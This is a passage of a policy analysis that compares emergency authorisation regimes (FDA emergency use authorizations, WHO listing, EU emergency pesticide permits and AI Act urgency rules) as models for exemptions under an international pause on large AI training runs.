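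The Health Secretary's declaration serves only to allow authorizations. HHS determined on 31 January 2020 that COVID-19 was a public health emergency, but according to FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance*, this did not let FDA authorize anything. FDA had to wait for a separate determination and declaration, which the Health Secretary issued for diagnostic tests on 4 February.

FDA then has to reach four conclusions about the product:

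- The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against the disease.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Because of this sequence, a manufacturer cannot establish an emergency just by claiming one. But the three decisions are not fully independent. The Health Secretary may make both the determination and the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018), and the head of FDA works for the Health Secretary. The law also leaves all these decisions to the agencies' discretion, so courts have little room to review them. The main outside check is that HHS must publish every determination and declaration,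 and FDA must publish every authorization with its reasons.

The military version involves two departments. On 15 July 2026 the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) determined that American forces faced a heightened risk of attacks that could leave them in severe pain. The Health Secretary issued a declaration for pain drugs 47 days later. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) lists firearms, projectiles and explosives among the agents. These are a danger to any army at any time, so requiring a second department's approval does little to limit when the power can be used.

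### The standard of evidence

For ordinary approval, a drug company must provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that its drug works. For a medical device, the standard is "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective, according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In an emergency, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective". In *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe this as a lower statutory bar to reaching the market.

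How much lower the standard of evidence is depends on the case. In its 2017 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*, FDA says it will weigh all the available evidence, which may include foreign trials, animal experiments and laboratory work on cells. For some diagnostic tests it may accept laboratory results alone. The law requires FDA to consider data from controlled trials only "if available", so an applicant without a controlled trial can still succeed.

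Under the guidance, one approved treatment does not automatically rule out an emergency authorization for another. FDA may treat the approved alternative as unavailable if there is not enough of it to meet the emergency. It may treat it as inadequate if some patients are allergic to it or cannot swallow tablets, or if the microbe may be resistant to it.

### Conditions and endings

For an unapproved product, FDA must, as far as practicable, require the manufacturer to keep records and require that harmful effects be monitored and reported. Doctors must be told what is known about the product's benefits and risks and how much is unknown. Patients must be told the same, and that they may refuse the product. FDA can also limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it.

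FDA may require that data be collected on whether the product works, but it does not have to, and the law does not treat emergency use as a clinical trial. A product could therefore reach thousands of patients without anyone learning much about its effects, which is why the 2017 guidance encourages manufacturers to propose controlled trials that run alongside an authorization.

An authorization lasts until the Health Secretary ends the declaration or FDA revokes the authorization. FDA must review each authorization periodically and can revoke it if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if revocation is appropriate to protect public health or safety. After an authorization ends, patients already being treated may continue if their doctors find it necessary. The Health Secretary must announce the end of a declaration far enough ahead for companies to deal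 with their remaining stock.

After a year, HHS must also write to the manufacturer explaining what is preventing ordinary approval and what each side will do about it. This helps keep a full review moving. But the law doesn't require HHS to publish the explanation, so the public may never find out why a product is still under emergency authorization.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 27 March 2020, the Health Secretary made COVID-19 drugs eligible for emergency authorization (HHS, 2020). The next day, an HHS office that develops and buys emergency medicines asked FDA to authorize the use of two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, from the national stockpile. FDA agreed the same day. The determination, declaration, request and authorization all came from HHS, which includes FDA.

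In a memorandum explaining why it was withdrawing the authorization, FDA described the evidence it had originally relied on (FDA (2020)). Both drugs had stopped the virus in cell cultures. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. A French survey of 20 patients found that the amount of virus fell over six days, but researchers had not randomly assigned patients to treatment. The drugs' side effects, including heart rhythm disturbances, were familiar from decades of use against malaria. FDA limited the authorization to hospital patients weighing at least 50 kilograms who could not take part in a clinical trial.

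*FDA Seeks to Restore Credibility with EUA Revocation for HCQ* (Wechsler, 2020) reported that medical authorities criticised the decision to authorize the drugs for its lack of evidence and its danger to patients with heart problems. FDA defended the decision by saying that doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely. That had made it difficult to keep enough for patients who took them for approved uses, such as lupus, and for the trials that could show whether they worked. Supplies from the stockpile would have eased the shortage, but people could also take the authorization as official endorsement.

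The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 79 days. By then a randomised trial of 150 hospital patients had found that those on hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than the others. A large randomised trial had also found no benefit in deaths, length of hospital stay or need for ventilation.

Another reason for the revocation did not depend on data from new patients. FDA's pharmacologists reviewed the papers behind the original decision and found that they had predicted the drugs' effect by comparing the concentration that worked in a dish with the total amount of drug that builds up in the lungs. They should have used the level of free drug in a patient's blood plasma, which was far too low to stop the virus at the authorized doses. Higher doses would have been toxic. The pharmacologists filed this review on 15 May, but much of it could have been done in March if FDA had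 allowed more time or asked a second team to check the reasoning.

The revocation took effect immediately, except for patients already taking the drugs. Hydroxychloroquine stayed in pharmacies because it was still approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The chloroquine products in the stockpile had no such approval, so nobody could legally market them.

### Antibody tests on notice alone

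Antibody tests check the blood for signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020, FDA published guidance that let developers sell the tests without authorization while the agency concentrated on tests for active infection, according to Medical Device Network. Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April the number had reached 164, Fierce Biotech reported.

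Many of the antibody tests worked badly, and the FDA tightened the rules in May 2020. By early 2021 it had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on a list for import inspection, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*.

In *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2021), Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed". They had planned to revisit it after authorizing several tests, but the market filled up first. They also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, MedTech Dive reported. They concluded that FDA should authorize such tests before they go on sale.

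The policy resembled the ozone treaty's emergency clause, except that the clause had a 20-tonne limit and FDA set no limit on the number of manufacturers or tests. The policy saved manufacturers time at the start, but every notice gave FDA staff another product to check afterwards, when people were already relying on the results.

### The first COVID-19 vaccine

FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 (Federal Register, 2025). The evidence was much stronger than the statute's "may be effective" standard requires. The trial randomly assigned about 44,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 cases of COVID-19 in the main analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which corresponds to an efficacy of 95%.

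The trial's median follow-up after the second dose was about two months, the minimum FDA had told manufacturers to expect, so nobody could know how long protection would last. A trial of that size can also miss rare side effects. If a vaccine harms one person in 50,000, the expected number of cases among the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in the trial is less than one.

The FDA gave the vaccine full approval in August 2021, eight months after authorizing it. Provisional authorization worked as intended, since people at high risk could get the vaccine that winter while the trial continued and the company prepared for a full review.

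The same statutory wording allowed FDA to authorize a drug in March based on a survey of 20 patients and a vaccine in December based on a trial of 44,000 people. FDA had good reason to require more evidence for a vaccine, which millions of healthy people would take, than for a drug for hospital patients. But the law left that choice to FDA, and officials under pressure could have chosen differently.

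Emergency authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines remained in effect alongside the approvals until 27 August 2025, when FDA revoked all three authorizations and approved updated vaccines for people at higher risk. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented this as a promise kept, RAPS reported. According to NewsNation, he had petitioned FDA in 2021, before he took office, to rescind the authorizations. A company that depends on a revocable permission therefore has to consider who will have the power to revoke it, as well as what the evidence will show.

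### What remains in December 2026

The COVID-19 public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the emergency use authorizations continued because they rested on separate declarations. Two months earlier, HHS had amended the determination supporting them to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. FDA continued to authorize new products, such as Pemgarda, which was first authorized in March 2024 and helps protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19.

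On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that the circumstances justifying the four COVID-19 declarations no longer existed. HHS's reason was that approved treatments were now broadly available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). Respiratory Therapy reported that Kennedy said ending the declarations would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". But companies get 180 days' notice for devices and a year for drugs, so all four declarations are still in force in early December 2026.

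FDA's general list, *Emergency Use Authorization*, showed in July 2026 that several older declarations also still supported authorizations. HHS has since added the declaration for battlefield pain.

| Threat | Products covered | Declaration in effect since | Announced end |
|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 bird flu | Tests | April 2013 | None |
| MERS | Tests | May 2013 | None |
| Ebola | Tests | August 2014 | None |
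| Zika | Tests | February 2016 | None |
| Nerve agents and some insecticides | Injected treatments | April 2017 | None |
| Bleeding from combat injuries | Freeze-dried plasma | July 2018 | None |
| COVID-19 | Tests, respirators and other devices | February and March 2020 (three declarations) | 26 December 2026 |
| COVID-19 | Drugs and biological products | March 2020 | 29 June 2027 |
| Mpox | Vaccines and tests | August and September 2022 (two declarations) | None |
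| New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite | Animal drugs | August 2025 | None |
| Battlefield pain | Drugs | August 2026 | None |

FDA's list *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* still included six COVID-19 drugs in September. Two of them, Paxlovid and baricitinib, have full approval for adults and need emergency authorization only for younger patients. Lagevrio, an antiviral, has had emergency authorization for almost five years. Its authorization covers only patients who cannot get, or should not take, the other treatments, so FDA is still applying the test of alternatives.

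Keeping some of the old authorizations makes sense because MERS and Ebola can return, and a company may have little reason to pay for full approval of a test it rarely sells. FDA has since cleared or approved some products through its ordinary procedures, including several Zika tests in 2019 and 2020.

Other cases are harder to defend as responses to an emergency. In July 2024 HHS widened its 2013 determination on H7N9 to cover every influenza A virus with pandemic potential. FDA's list also includes a 2011 authorization for distributing an antibiotic against anthrax. The agency had a replacement for the authorization by 2016, but in July 2026 it still said it was going to terminate the original.

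An emergency authorization can also allow a product that has uses beyond the emergency. In November 2026 FDA authorized a Roche test that detects syphilis, herpes and mpox from a single swab, according to a National Institutes of Health release carried by Newsroom America. The authorization presumably rests on the mpox declaration of 2022. Patients may well benefit from a quick syphilis test, even though syphilis is not part of that emergency. The problem would be more serious with AI, because a general model that a government trained to find software flaws would also have many other abilities.

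### The World Health Organization's version

The World Health Organization (WHO) has an international counterpart, the Emergency Use Listing. During a public health emergency, manufacturers can ask WHO to assess unlicensed vaccines, treatments and tests using the data available so far. They must agree to finish developing the product and to apply for prequalification, WHO's ordinary approval. WHO listed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 31 December 2020, twenty days after FDA authorized it.

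UN agencies rely on a listing when they buy medicines, and governments without large regulators can base their own decisions on it, but the listing does not itself allow anyone to use a product. An AI pause would need a binding decision, because a training run in one country could endanger everyone, whereas a country's choice of vaccine mainly affects its own patients. International staff could still assess the technical file before governments vote, which would help ministries with few experts of their own.

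### How far the analogy with AI training goes

The separate trigger would be worth copying. If a developer could apply only after someone else had declared an epidemic or a major cyberattack, it could not claim a commercial deadline as an emergency. The hydroxychloroquine case shows the risk of letting one department control every step. Under a pause, the body that declares the emergency should be separate from both the one that wants the model and the one that approves it. Negotiators should also avoid the phrase "significant potential", because there is always a significant potential for cyberattacks. Outsiders may find some triggers easier to verify than others.

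The test of alternatives may suit AI even better than it suits medicine, because reviewers could ask a health ministry to run existing models on the actual problem and submit the results. A good enough model could also be "unavailable" in FDA's sense if defenders against a cyberattack had too few chips to run it. Governments could then lend them chips instead of permitting a new training run.

An exemption from the pause could also carry conditions like FDA's, specifying the model's purpose, who may run it, what records they must keep and which incidents they must report. Pause officials should make evidence collection compulsory, because FDA's version is optional and can produce little useful information.

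The analogy is weakest on the evidence about the product itself. By the time the FDA judges a medicine, scientists have tested it on cells or animals, and often on people, whereas the case for an untrained model depends on a forecast from smaller ones. A training request is therefore closer to hydroxychloroquine than to the vaccine. Cell cultures gave real evidence about hydroxychloroquine, but the inference that it would work in the lungs was wrong. A forecast from small models to a large one could fail in a similar way, and the error might not show until training was well under way.

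A closer medical parallel is permission to start a clinical trial, which comes before any decision about general use. In its guidance, FDA expects many unapproved products to be in such trials before anyone requests an emergency authorization. An AI agreement could divide its exemption in the same way. Officials would first permit training in a sealed facility, and after testing the finished model they would decide separately whether anyone could use it. The second decision could follow FDA's criteria fairly closely. The weakness of this approach is its assumption that the model is safe while it is in the facility. Someone might steal it, and people who fear superintelligence, including Scher and colleagues, would not trust the facility to contain it.

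Patients may refuse an unapproved drug, and doctors must explain that choice, but people in other countries could not refuse the risks of a training run. This is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety than the FDA's balancing of benefits and risks does. Revoking an authorization is also more reliable for medicines, because a manufacturer can take back unused tablets, while a trained model is easy to copy.

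Preparation before an emergency carries over to AI training with few difficulties. FDA encourages manufacturers to submit data before there is a declaration or a formal request, and it can authorize a product on the basis of a threat alone. According to its guidance, this is because people would need medicine within hours of some attacks. Shuren and Stenzel wanted the government to set up independent evaluation of tests before the next outbreak, partly so that developers would not have to search for patient samples, according to RAPS. In November 2026 FDA finalised guidance on how manufacturers should validate tests for new pathogens, including in submissions made before an emergency, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*.

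Pause officials could do similar work for the emergencies they can foresee. They could approve a secure facility, examine the training plan and data for a vaccine-design model, and agree on the tests that existing models would have to fail before a new one could be trained. When an epidemic came, they would already have reviewed the technical file, but would still have to decide whether the epidemic justified the training run.

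## Emergency permits for banned pesticides in Europe

A European Union government that wants to issue an emergency permit for a pesticide decides for itself whether there is an emergency. Unlike the FDA, it doesn't need another official to declare one first, and it faces no fixed limit like the ozone treaty's 20 tonnes. European governments have issued thousands of these permits, often for the same pest on the same crop year after year. Some were for insecticides that the EU had banned because they endanger bees.

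### Article 53

A pesticide normally needs two approvals. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approves the active substance (the ingredient that controls the pest) after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses its risks. Each member state then authorises the products that contain it. Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) lets a government bypass this procedure "in special circumstances". The government may allow a product to be sold for up to 120 days, for limited and controlled use, if this appears necessary because of a danger that no other reasonable means can contain. It must immediately inform the other member states and the Commission.

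The other governments don't vote before a state issues an emergency permit. The Commission can ask EFSA for an opinion, due within a month, and the EU can then decide whether the state that issued the permit may extend or repeat it, or must withdraw it. Mattioli writes in *Member States' Discretion in Emergency Pesticide Authorisations* that the Commission has made little use of this power.

Article 53 does not define special circumstances. *What is an emergency?* (2022), by the legal scholar Yaffa Epstein with Chapron and Verheggen, notes that the 1991 law it replaced required an "unforeseeable" danger. The 2009 text dropped that word but added the title "Emergency situations in plant protection". Epstein and her co-authors infer that the danger should still be at least partly unexpected, though they acknowledge arguments the other way.

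The 120-day limit is also weaker than it looks, because farmers sow most crops once a year. A government can issue a new permit each spring and let farmers treat the whole crop indefinitely, with no permit exceeding 120 days. The same limit would do little to restrain AI developers, since a 90-day training run would fit inside it.

*Emergency Authorization Protocols and Related Public Consultation* (Streissl, 2025) reports EFSA's count of 4,754 emergency permits from 2016 to 2023, for approved and unapproved substances combined. About 77% were repeats. More than a fifth had recurred for at least five years, and 2% for all eight.

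Mattioli cites a study for the European Parliament that examined the 2017 permits. Only 27% of the notifications referred explicitly to special circumstances, and about 18% mentioned a new or growing pest. Agricultural and forestry companies and associations had requested 38% of the permits, pesticide manufacturers or the seed industry 31%, and public authorities 23%. A poorly completed form leaves other governments very little to check, though it does not prove that the danger was invented.

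The United States has a stricter procedure but has had similar trouble. Under section 18 of the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can exempt a state or federal agency from the ordinary rules in an emergency, usually for up to a year. EPA's regulations define an emergency as an urgent, non-routine situation, and the applicant needs EPA's consent first except in a short-term crisis. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, warned in 1991 that repeat exemptions created a potential for abuse. In 2018 EPA's own inspector general found that the agency had no outcome measures to show how well the process protected health and the environment. Requiring a second body's consent therefore does not guarantee that exemptions stay exceptional.

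### Neonicotinoids on sugar beet

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that seed companies often coat seeds with. The chemical circulates in the sap and protects the young plant for about 12 weeks. In 2013 the EU restricted three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, because of the risk to bees. Growers could still use treated sugar beet seed because they harvest beet before it flowers, so bees rarely encounter its pollen. But residues stay in the soil, and flowering crops planted later can take them up. In May 2018 the Commission banned all use of the three outside permanent greenhouses.

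Less than five months later, on 19 October 2018, Belgium issued emergency permits for two products to treat sugar beet seed, one containing clothianidin and the other thiamethoxam. In December it added four permits for sowing treated seeds of beet, carrot, lettuce and several kinds of chicory. All six were for the spring of 2019.

The Belgian authorities were worried about virus yellows, a group of aphid-borne diseases that reduce the beet's yield and sugar content. They called severe outbreaks "a near certainty" but said nobody could know in advance where they would occur. Epstein and colleagues think both statements weaken the claim of an emergency. A danger that is nearly certain every year is hard to describe as a special circumstance, and because farmers cannot know at sowing where the outbreaks will be, they will put treated seed into some fields that would have had no serious outbreak.

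Many other governments did the same. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency permits for banned pesticides from 2019 to 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. Austria, Finland and Denmark granted the most, according to Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*.

Growers wanted treated seed because a few aphids can spread a virus widely, so a farmer who waits to see them may already be too late. Sprays cost more, need several applications and often miss aphids on the inner face of the leaves. In one study that Epstein and colleagues cite, beet grown from neonicotinoid-treated seed where pests were present gave on average 7% more sugar than beet grown without any insecticide. Other studies suggest larger losses without treatment. The beet industry also argued that higher costs would leave it unable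 to compete with cheaper sugar from outside the EU.

The number of growers who could have managed without the permits is less clear. Epstein and colleagues wrote that 99% of Belgian beet production used neonicotinoids, so there was little evidence of what would happen if growers stopped using them. PAN Europe's *Why EFSA's assessments of Member States' 120-days derogations on pesticides are flawed* gives a share under 20%, with the other growers relying on alternatives. The two figures may refer to different seasons. If the lower figure is right for any recent year, most Belgian beet growers were already managing without the exemption.

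### EFSA's two rounds of checks

The Commission first asked EFSA to examine neonicotinoid permits that seven countries had issued in 2017, before the full outdoor ban. Agronapló (2018) lists the countries as Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. EFSA used a method it had developed that year for judging whether an insecticide was needed against a serious danger to plant health. It did not find every use justified, and in February 2020, after two more growing seasons, the Commission barred Lithuania and Romania from repeating certain permits.

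A second round covered sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* describes 17 permits from 11 countries for the three restricted insecticides and thiacloprid, a fourth neonicotinoid. The EU had declined to renew thiacloprid's approval because it could contaminate groundwater. The governments sent EFSA the original applications and their own evaluations. For each pest, they had to list every authorised pesticide that could control it, every available method that did not use insecticide, and any research under way or planned.

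EFSA concluded that all 17 permits were justified. In some cases it found no alternative, chemical or otherwise. In others there were alternatives, but the pest might become resistant to them.

PAN Europe objects that EFSA accepted the governments' information without checking it. In the Belgian assessment, as quoted by the group, EFSA called Belgium's data "fully reliable" and said it had done no further research to validate them. According to PAN Europe, Belgium had not told EFSA that it had also issued emergency permits for two sprays, sulfoxaflor and spirotetramat, against the same pests. Farmers could have used these only where monitoring showed that aphids were a problem. If the group is right, EFSA was working from an incomplete list of alternatives and could not have known it. EFSA should at least have had the chance to consider the sprays, even if a second emergency permit is arguably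 a poor substitute for an ordinary alternative.

PAN Europe also argues, less convincingly, that EFSA contradicted itself by calling crop rotation highly effective against wireworm in Belgian beet but only moderately effective in Croatia. The Croatian passage it quotes covers rotation, fertilisation and tillage together, and beet insects in general. Local conditions might also explain some of the difference, but EFSA would have needed its own evidence to show that.

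The objection about resistance matters more for repeated permits. EFSA's method favours keeping several families of insecticide available, because pests adapt faster when farmers rely on one. Each time the EU bans a family, fewer remain, and the argument for an emergency permit gets stronger. PAN Europe calls this a lock-in. The danger of resistance is real, yet a government could cite it every year without any new outbreak. Under an AI pause, a government could likewise argue indefinitely that its cyber defenders needed a second or third model in case attackers learned to defeat the first.

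EFSA has since written more detailed protocols. The one for insecticides and products against mites was due in December 2025 and the one for fungicides in March 2026, with the remaining pesticides to follow by January 2027. Streissl describes flowcharts with the strictest tests for unapproved substances and common pests, and a shorter examination for pests under official quarantine. Assessors are supposed to consider non-chemical methods first and avoid repeating a permit for the same pest and crop. EFSA is building a database of alternatives so that assessors don't have to rely entirely on the applicant's list.

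More thorough checks take time, and at a meeting recorded in EFSA's *22nd Scientific Network for Risk Assessment in Plant Health* (2025), Portugal's representative worried that the draft protocols were too slow and burdensome for emergencies. The representative also worried that limiting the number of permits would conflict with the need to control quarantine pests. These worries are reasonable when an insect has just arrived, but by a permit's fifth year there has been ample time for a full examination.

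### The Court of Justice ruling of January 2023

Two campaign groups and a beekeeper challenged the Belgian permits in January 2019. Two years later, Belgium's highest administrative court, the Council of State, sent five questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered the first two on 19 January 2023 in *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (C-162/21).

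They began from the principle that courts should interpret exceptions strictly. Article 53 lets governments depart from Article 28, which requires national authorisation before a product can be sold or used. Authorisation ordinarily requires an approved active substance, so an emergency permit can cover a product whose active substance is not approved. But the prohibition on treated seeds rested on Article 49, and Article 53 does not let governments depart from Article 49.

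The Court also relied on the purpose of the law, which puts protecting health and the environment ahead of plant production. Allowing seeds that the Commission had prohibited after an EFSA assessment would reverse that priority. Even in an emergency, therefore, a government may not permit the sale or sowing of treated seeds that an EU regulation expressly prohibits, or the sale of products to treat them.

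The judges therefore saw no need to answer the other three questions. The Council of State had asked whether a danger could justify an emergency permit if it was only plausible, whether it could do so if it was foreseeable, common or even cyclical, and whether the competitiveness of European farming mattered as much as health and the environment. An answer to the second question would have settled whether a government may treat a pest that returns every year as an emergency each time. That question remains open for every pesticide use that the EU has not expressly banned.

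Belgium (2023) read the judgment narrowly. It stopped issuing emergency permits for seeds treated with any of five substances whose approvals had expressly excluded that use, including seeds for export. It argued that it could still permit other uses of restricted substances, such as spraying crops in the open, because the case concerned only seeds. It also found it odd that the Court's reasoning still let a government permit seed treatment with a completely banned substance, provided that no EU regulation had specifically prohibited treated seeds.

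PAN Europe reads the judgment as ruling out emergency permits for any pesticide or use that the EU has banned on health or environmental grounds. The judgment partly supports both this reading and a narrower one limited to seeds. Its formal ruling mentions only seeds, and its argument from Article 49 applies only to them, but its argument about priorities would apply equally to a spray that EFSA had found harmful.

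The Commission did not resolve the disagreement. It met officials from 24 member states in February 2023, and several warned of severe consequences for sugar beet, maize and sunflower growers. The Commission had not yet reached a final position, according to its *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). Mattioli reports that later that year it told a member of the European Parliament that it was following up with governments about permits issued after the ruling. But the Commission's guidance on Article 53 was still under review in May 2026, according to PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026).

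That letter also lists new permits. In 2026 Belgium allowed uses of the insecticide cypermethrin that the EU had banned in 2021, and Spain and Greece allowed abamectin in open fields although EU rules restrict it to enclosed spaces. PAN Europe further objects that EFSA's new protocols could still allow substances that have failed the safety criteria. Such permits may be lawful under Belgium's interpretation of the judgment.

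The Belgian Council of State annulled the country's neonicotinoid permits in October 2023, as Agence Europe reported in *Neonicotinoids, Belgian Council of State annuls Belgium's abusive derogations*. The case helped stop later permits, but farmers had sown the seeds covered by the 2018 permits more than four years before the ruling, so the insecticide was already in the soil.

Epstein and colleagues argue that emergency permission is easiest to justify when ordinary approval would probably follow if there were time. That reasoning favours limiting an emergency route under the MIRI draft to training runs that already need approval, rather than extending it to runs the draft bans. The parallel is loose because the EU banned the neonicotinoids after EFSA found a danger, while the draft bans runs for their size alone.

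### Slow approval as a cause of repeated permits

Manufacturers blame much of the repeated use of emergency permits on the ordinary authorisation procedure. CropLife Europe, their trade association, said after the 2023 ruling that it did not agree with using the permits regularly. It attributed them to delays in authorising alternatives and to governments' failure to recognise each other's authorisations, according to Krishak Jagat's *CropLife Europe's comment on the ECJ preliminary ruling on art 53* (2023). Bayer (2020), which made one of the two products that Belgium had permitted, argued that a product "not (or not yet) authorized" may be the only tool against an imminent threat.

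In the explanatory text of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that the ordinary procedure is slow and that national authorities miss their legal deadlines in most cases because they lack resources. The study for the European Parliament also found that many emergency permits were for products already going through authorisation. Not all products given emergency permits are harsh chemicals. In Austria, up to a third were for organic farming, according to BAES's *Guidelines for emergency situations in plant protection* (2016). Even PAN Europe sees a public benefit in early access to a new substance that would replace a more dangerous one.

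Delay explains the neonicotinoid permits less well. The EU had finished reviewing these substances for outdoor use and decided against it, so a faster procedure would only have produced the refusal sooner. Slow approval may have kept substitutes off the market, which left growers with fewer ways to cope with the ban. Governments could also have paid growers for their losses. Epstein and colleagues suggest that compensation should count as one of the "other reasonable means", because money can make up for lost sugar more easily than for lost bees.

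Slow reviews can also keep an old substance on sale. EU approvals expire, but the Commission may extend one temporarily if the renewal review is late through no fault of the applicant. In November 2021 it extended the approvals of nine substances in one regulation. One of them, the fungicide dimoxystrobin, was receiving its sixth extension. PAN Europe challenged that extension in case T-412/22, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in PAN Europe's favour on 19 November 2025.

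The Court of Justice of the EU held that an extension is temporary and exceptional, so the Commission may not grant one automatically or systematically. It must estimate how long each review will take and make the extension that long, "neither more nor less". The Commission had preferred short extensions that it could repeat, which the Court found unlawful (*Plant protection products*, 2025). The Commission must also examine whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for instance by submitting poor data. Otherwise a company could gain extra years of sales by submitting an incomplete file.

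The judgment concerned extensions of ordinary approvals, so it did not limit how often a government may repeat an emergency permit under Article 53. It also came too late to affect dimoxystrobin, whose approval the EU had refused to renew in 2023. PAN Europe complained in May 2026 that the Commission was still extending many approvals and now merely gave separate reasons for each.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would remove many of these deadlines. Most active substances would be approved without an end date, though the Commission could still select some for a new review. Approvals for substances with particularly worrying properties would still expire. The Commission expects this to free national experts to assess new products. If it does, growers should have more alternatives and less need for emergency permits. But a manufacturer has to defend its product again when an approval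 expires, and without an expiry date a doubtful substance could stay on sale until officials chose to review it.

The proposal would also double the maximum time for using up stocks of a withdrawn product to three years, to give farmers time to find a substitute. That might prevent some requests for emergency permits straight after a ban, but the product would stay in use for longer. Governments were still working on the text in June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

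Italy wants to make emergency permits easier to obtain. In November 2025 its agriculture minister asked for a simplified procedure that would let one country use a product another had permitted for the same emergency, if farming conditions and climate were comparable. Croatia and Poland supported the idea, Agence Europe reported, while Belgium asked for faster ordinary approval instead. Sharing permits would save small authorities from repeating the same assessment when a pest crosses a border. It would also let applicants go first to the most lenient government and then use its decision elsewhere. An AI pause would have the same serious weakness if members had to recognise each other's emergency exemptions.

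## Starting before approval, and what can be undone afterwards

A European farmer has to wait for an emergency permit before sowing treated seed, even if the government grants it readily. By contrast, two provisions of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, let police start using certain systems in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards. Neither provision covers training a model, but both specify what must happen if permission is refused. A pause agreement that let developers start training before approval would need a similar rule.

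### Live facial recognition and the 24-hour rule

Article 5 of the EU AI Act generally forbids police to identify people in public places in real time, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a watch list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three exceptions. Police may use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and to look for people suspected of certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

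Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before each use. But Article 5(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets them begin without it in "a duly justified situation of urgency" if they request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

The European Commission's *Recital 35*, a passage from the Act's preamble, explains what counts as urgent. Getting permission first must have been "effectively and objectively impossible", and police must explain why they could not ask earlier. The test is whether there was time to ask, so a serious crime does not automatically pass it. Police responding to a kidnapping, for example, may still have an hour to telephone a judge. Even in urgent cases, police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum,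 they must generally do this before deploying it.

The duty to delete covers the images the system captured and any matches. It does not cover material that police obtained lawfully in another way, which would presumably include a suspect's photograph already on file. Deletion cannot erase an officer's memory of where a suspect was standing or undo the time someone spent in custody. The Act reduces this harm by forbidding decisions with adverse legal effects that rest only on the system's output. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

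The 24-hour limit applies to the request, while Article 5 leaves the procedure for answering it to national law. If a judge took a week to refuse, police could use the system in the meantime, as long as they kept its use to the minimum necessary.

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left the urgency rule unchanged.

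There is little public evidence of how the rule works in practice. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reports that Italy's lower house halted a vote on a new facial recognition law on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition. Two months later, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country had begun live facial recognition, but this does not show that Italian police started without permission. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (Preuss, 2026) describes an early decision on authorising biometric identification. The authority considered how narrowly the request limited the place and time, and whether less intrusive methods would do. Preuss, a Czech lawyer, does not identify the authority or give the outcome.

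Better evidence may come from the authorities that oversee AI and data protection. The European Commission's *Recital 36* says that police should notify these authorities of each use, and that the authorities should report to the Commission every year. If those reports showed how often police started before approval and how often a judge then refused it, outsiders could begin to assess whether the risk of refusal deters weak claims.

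### High-risk systems before their assessment

The Act's other urgent procedure concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems for policing and critical infrastructure. Before anyone sells such a system or puts it into service, it needs a conformity assessment, which examines whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 46*, a national authority may allow a specific system in its own territory before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. *Recital 130* explains that getting a new technology quickly may be crucial to people's health and safety.

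This is provisional authorization because it lasts only while the assessment continues. But the authority must first conclude that the system complies with the requirements, which is what the assessment is supposed to determine. It would presumably have to decide based on an incomplete file.

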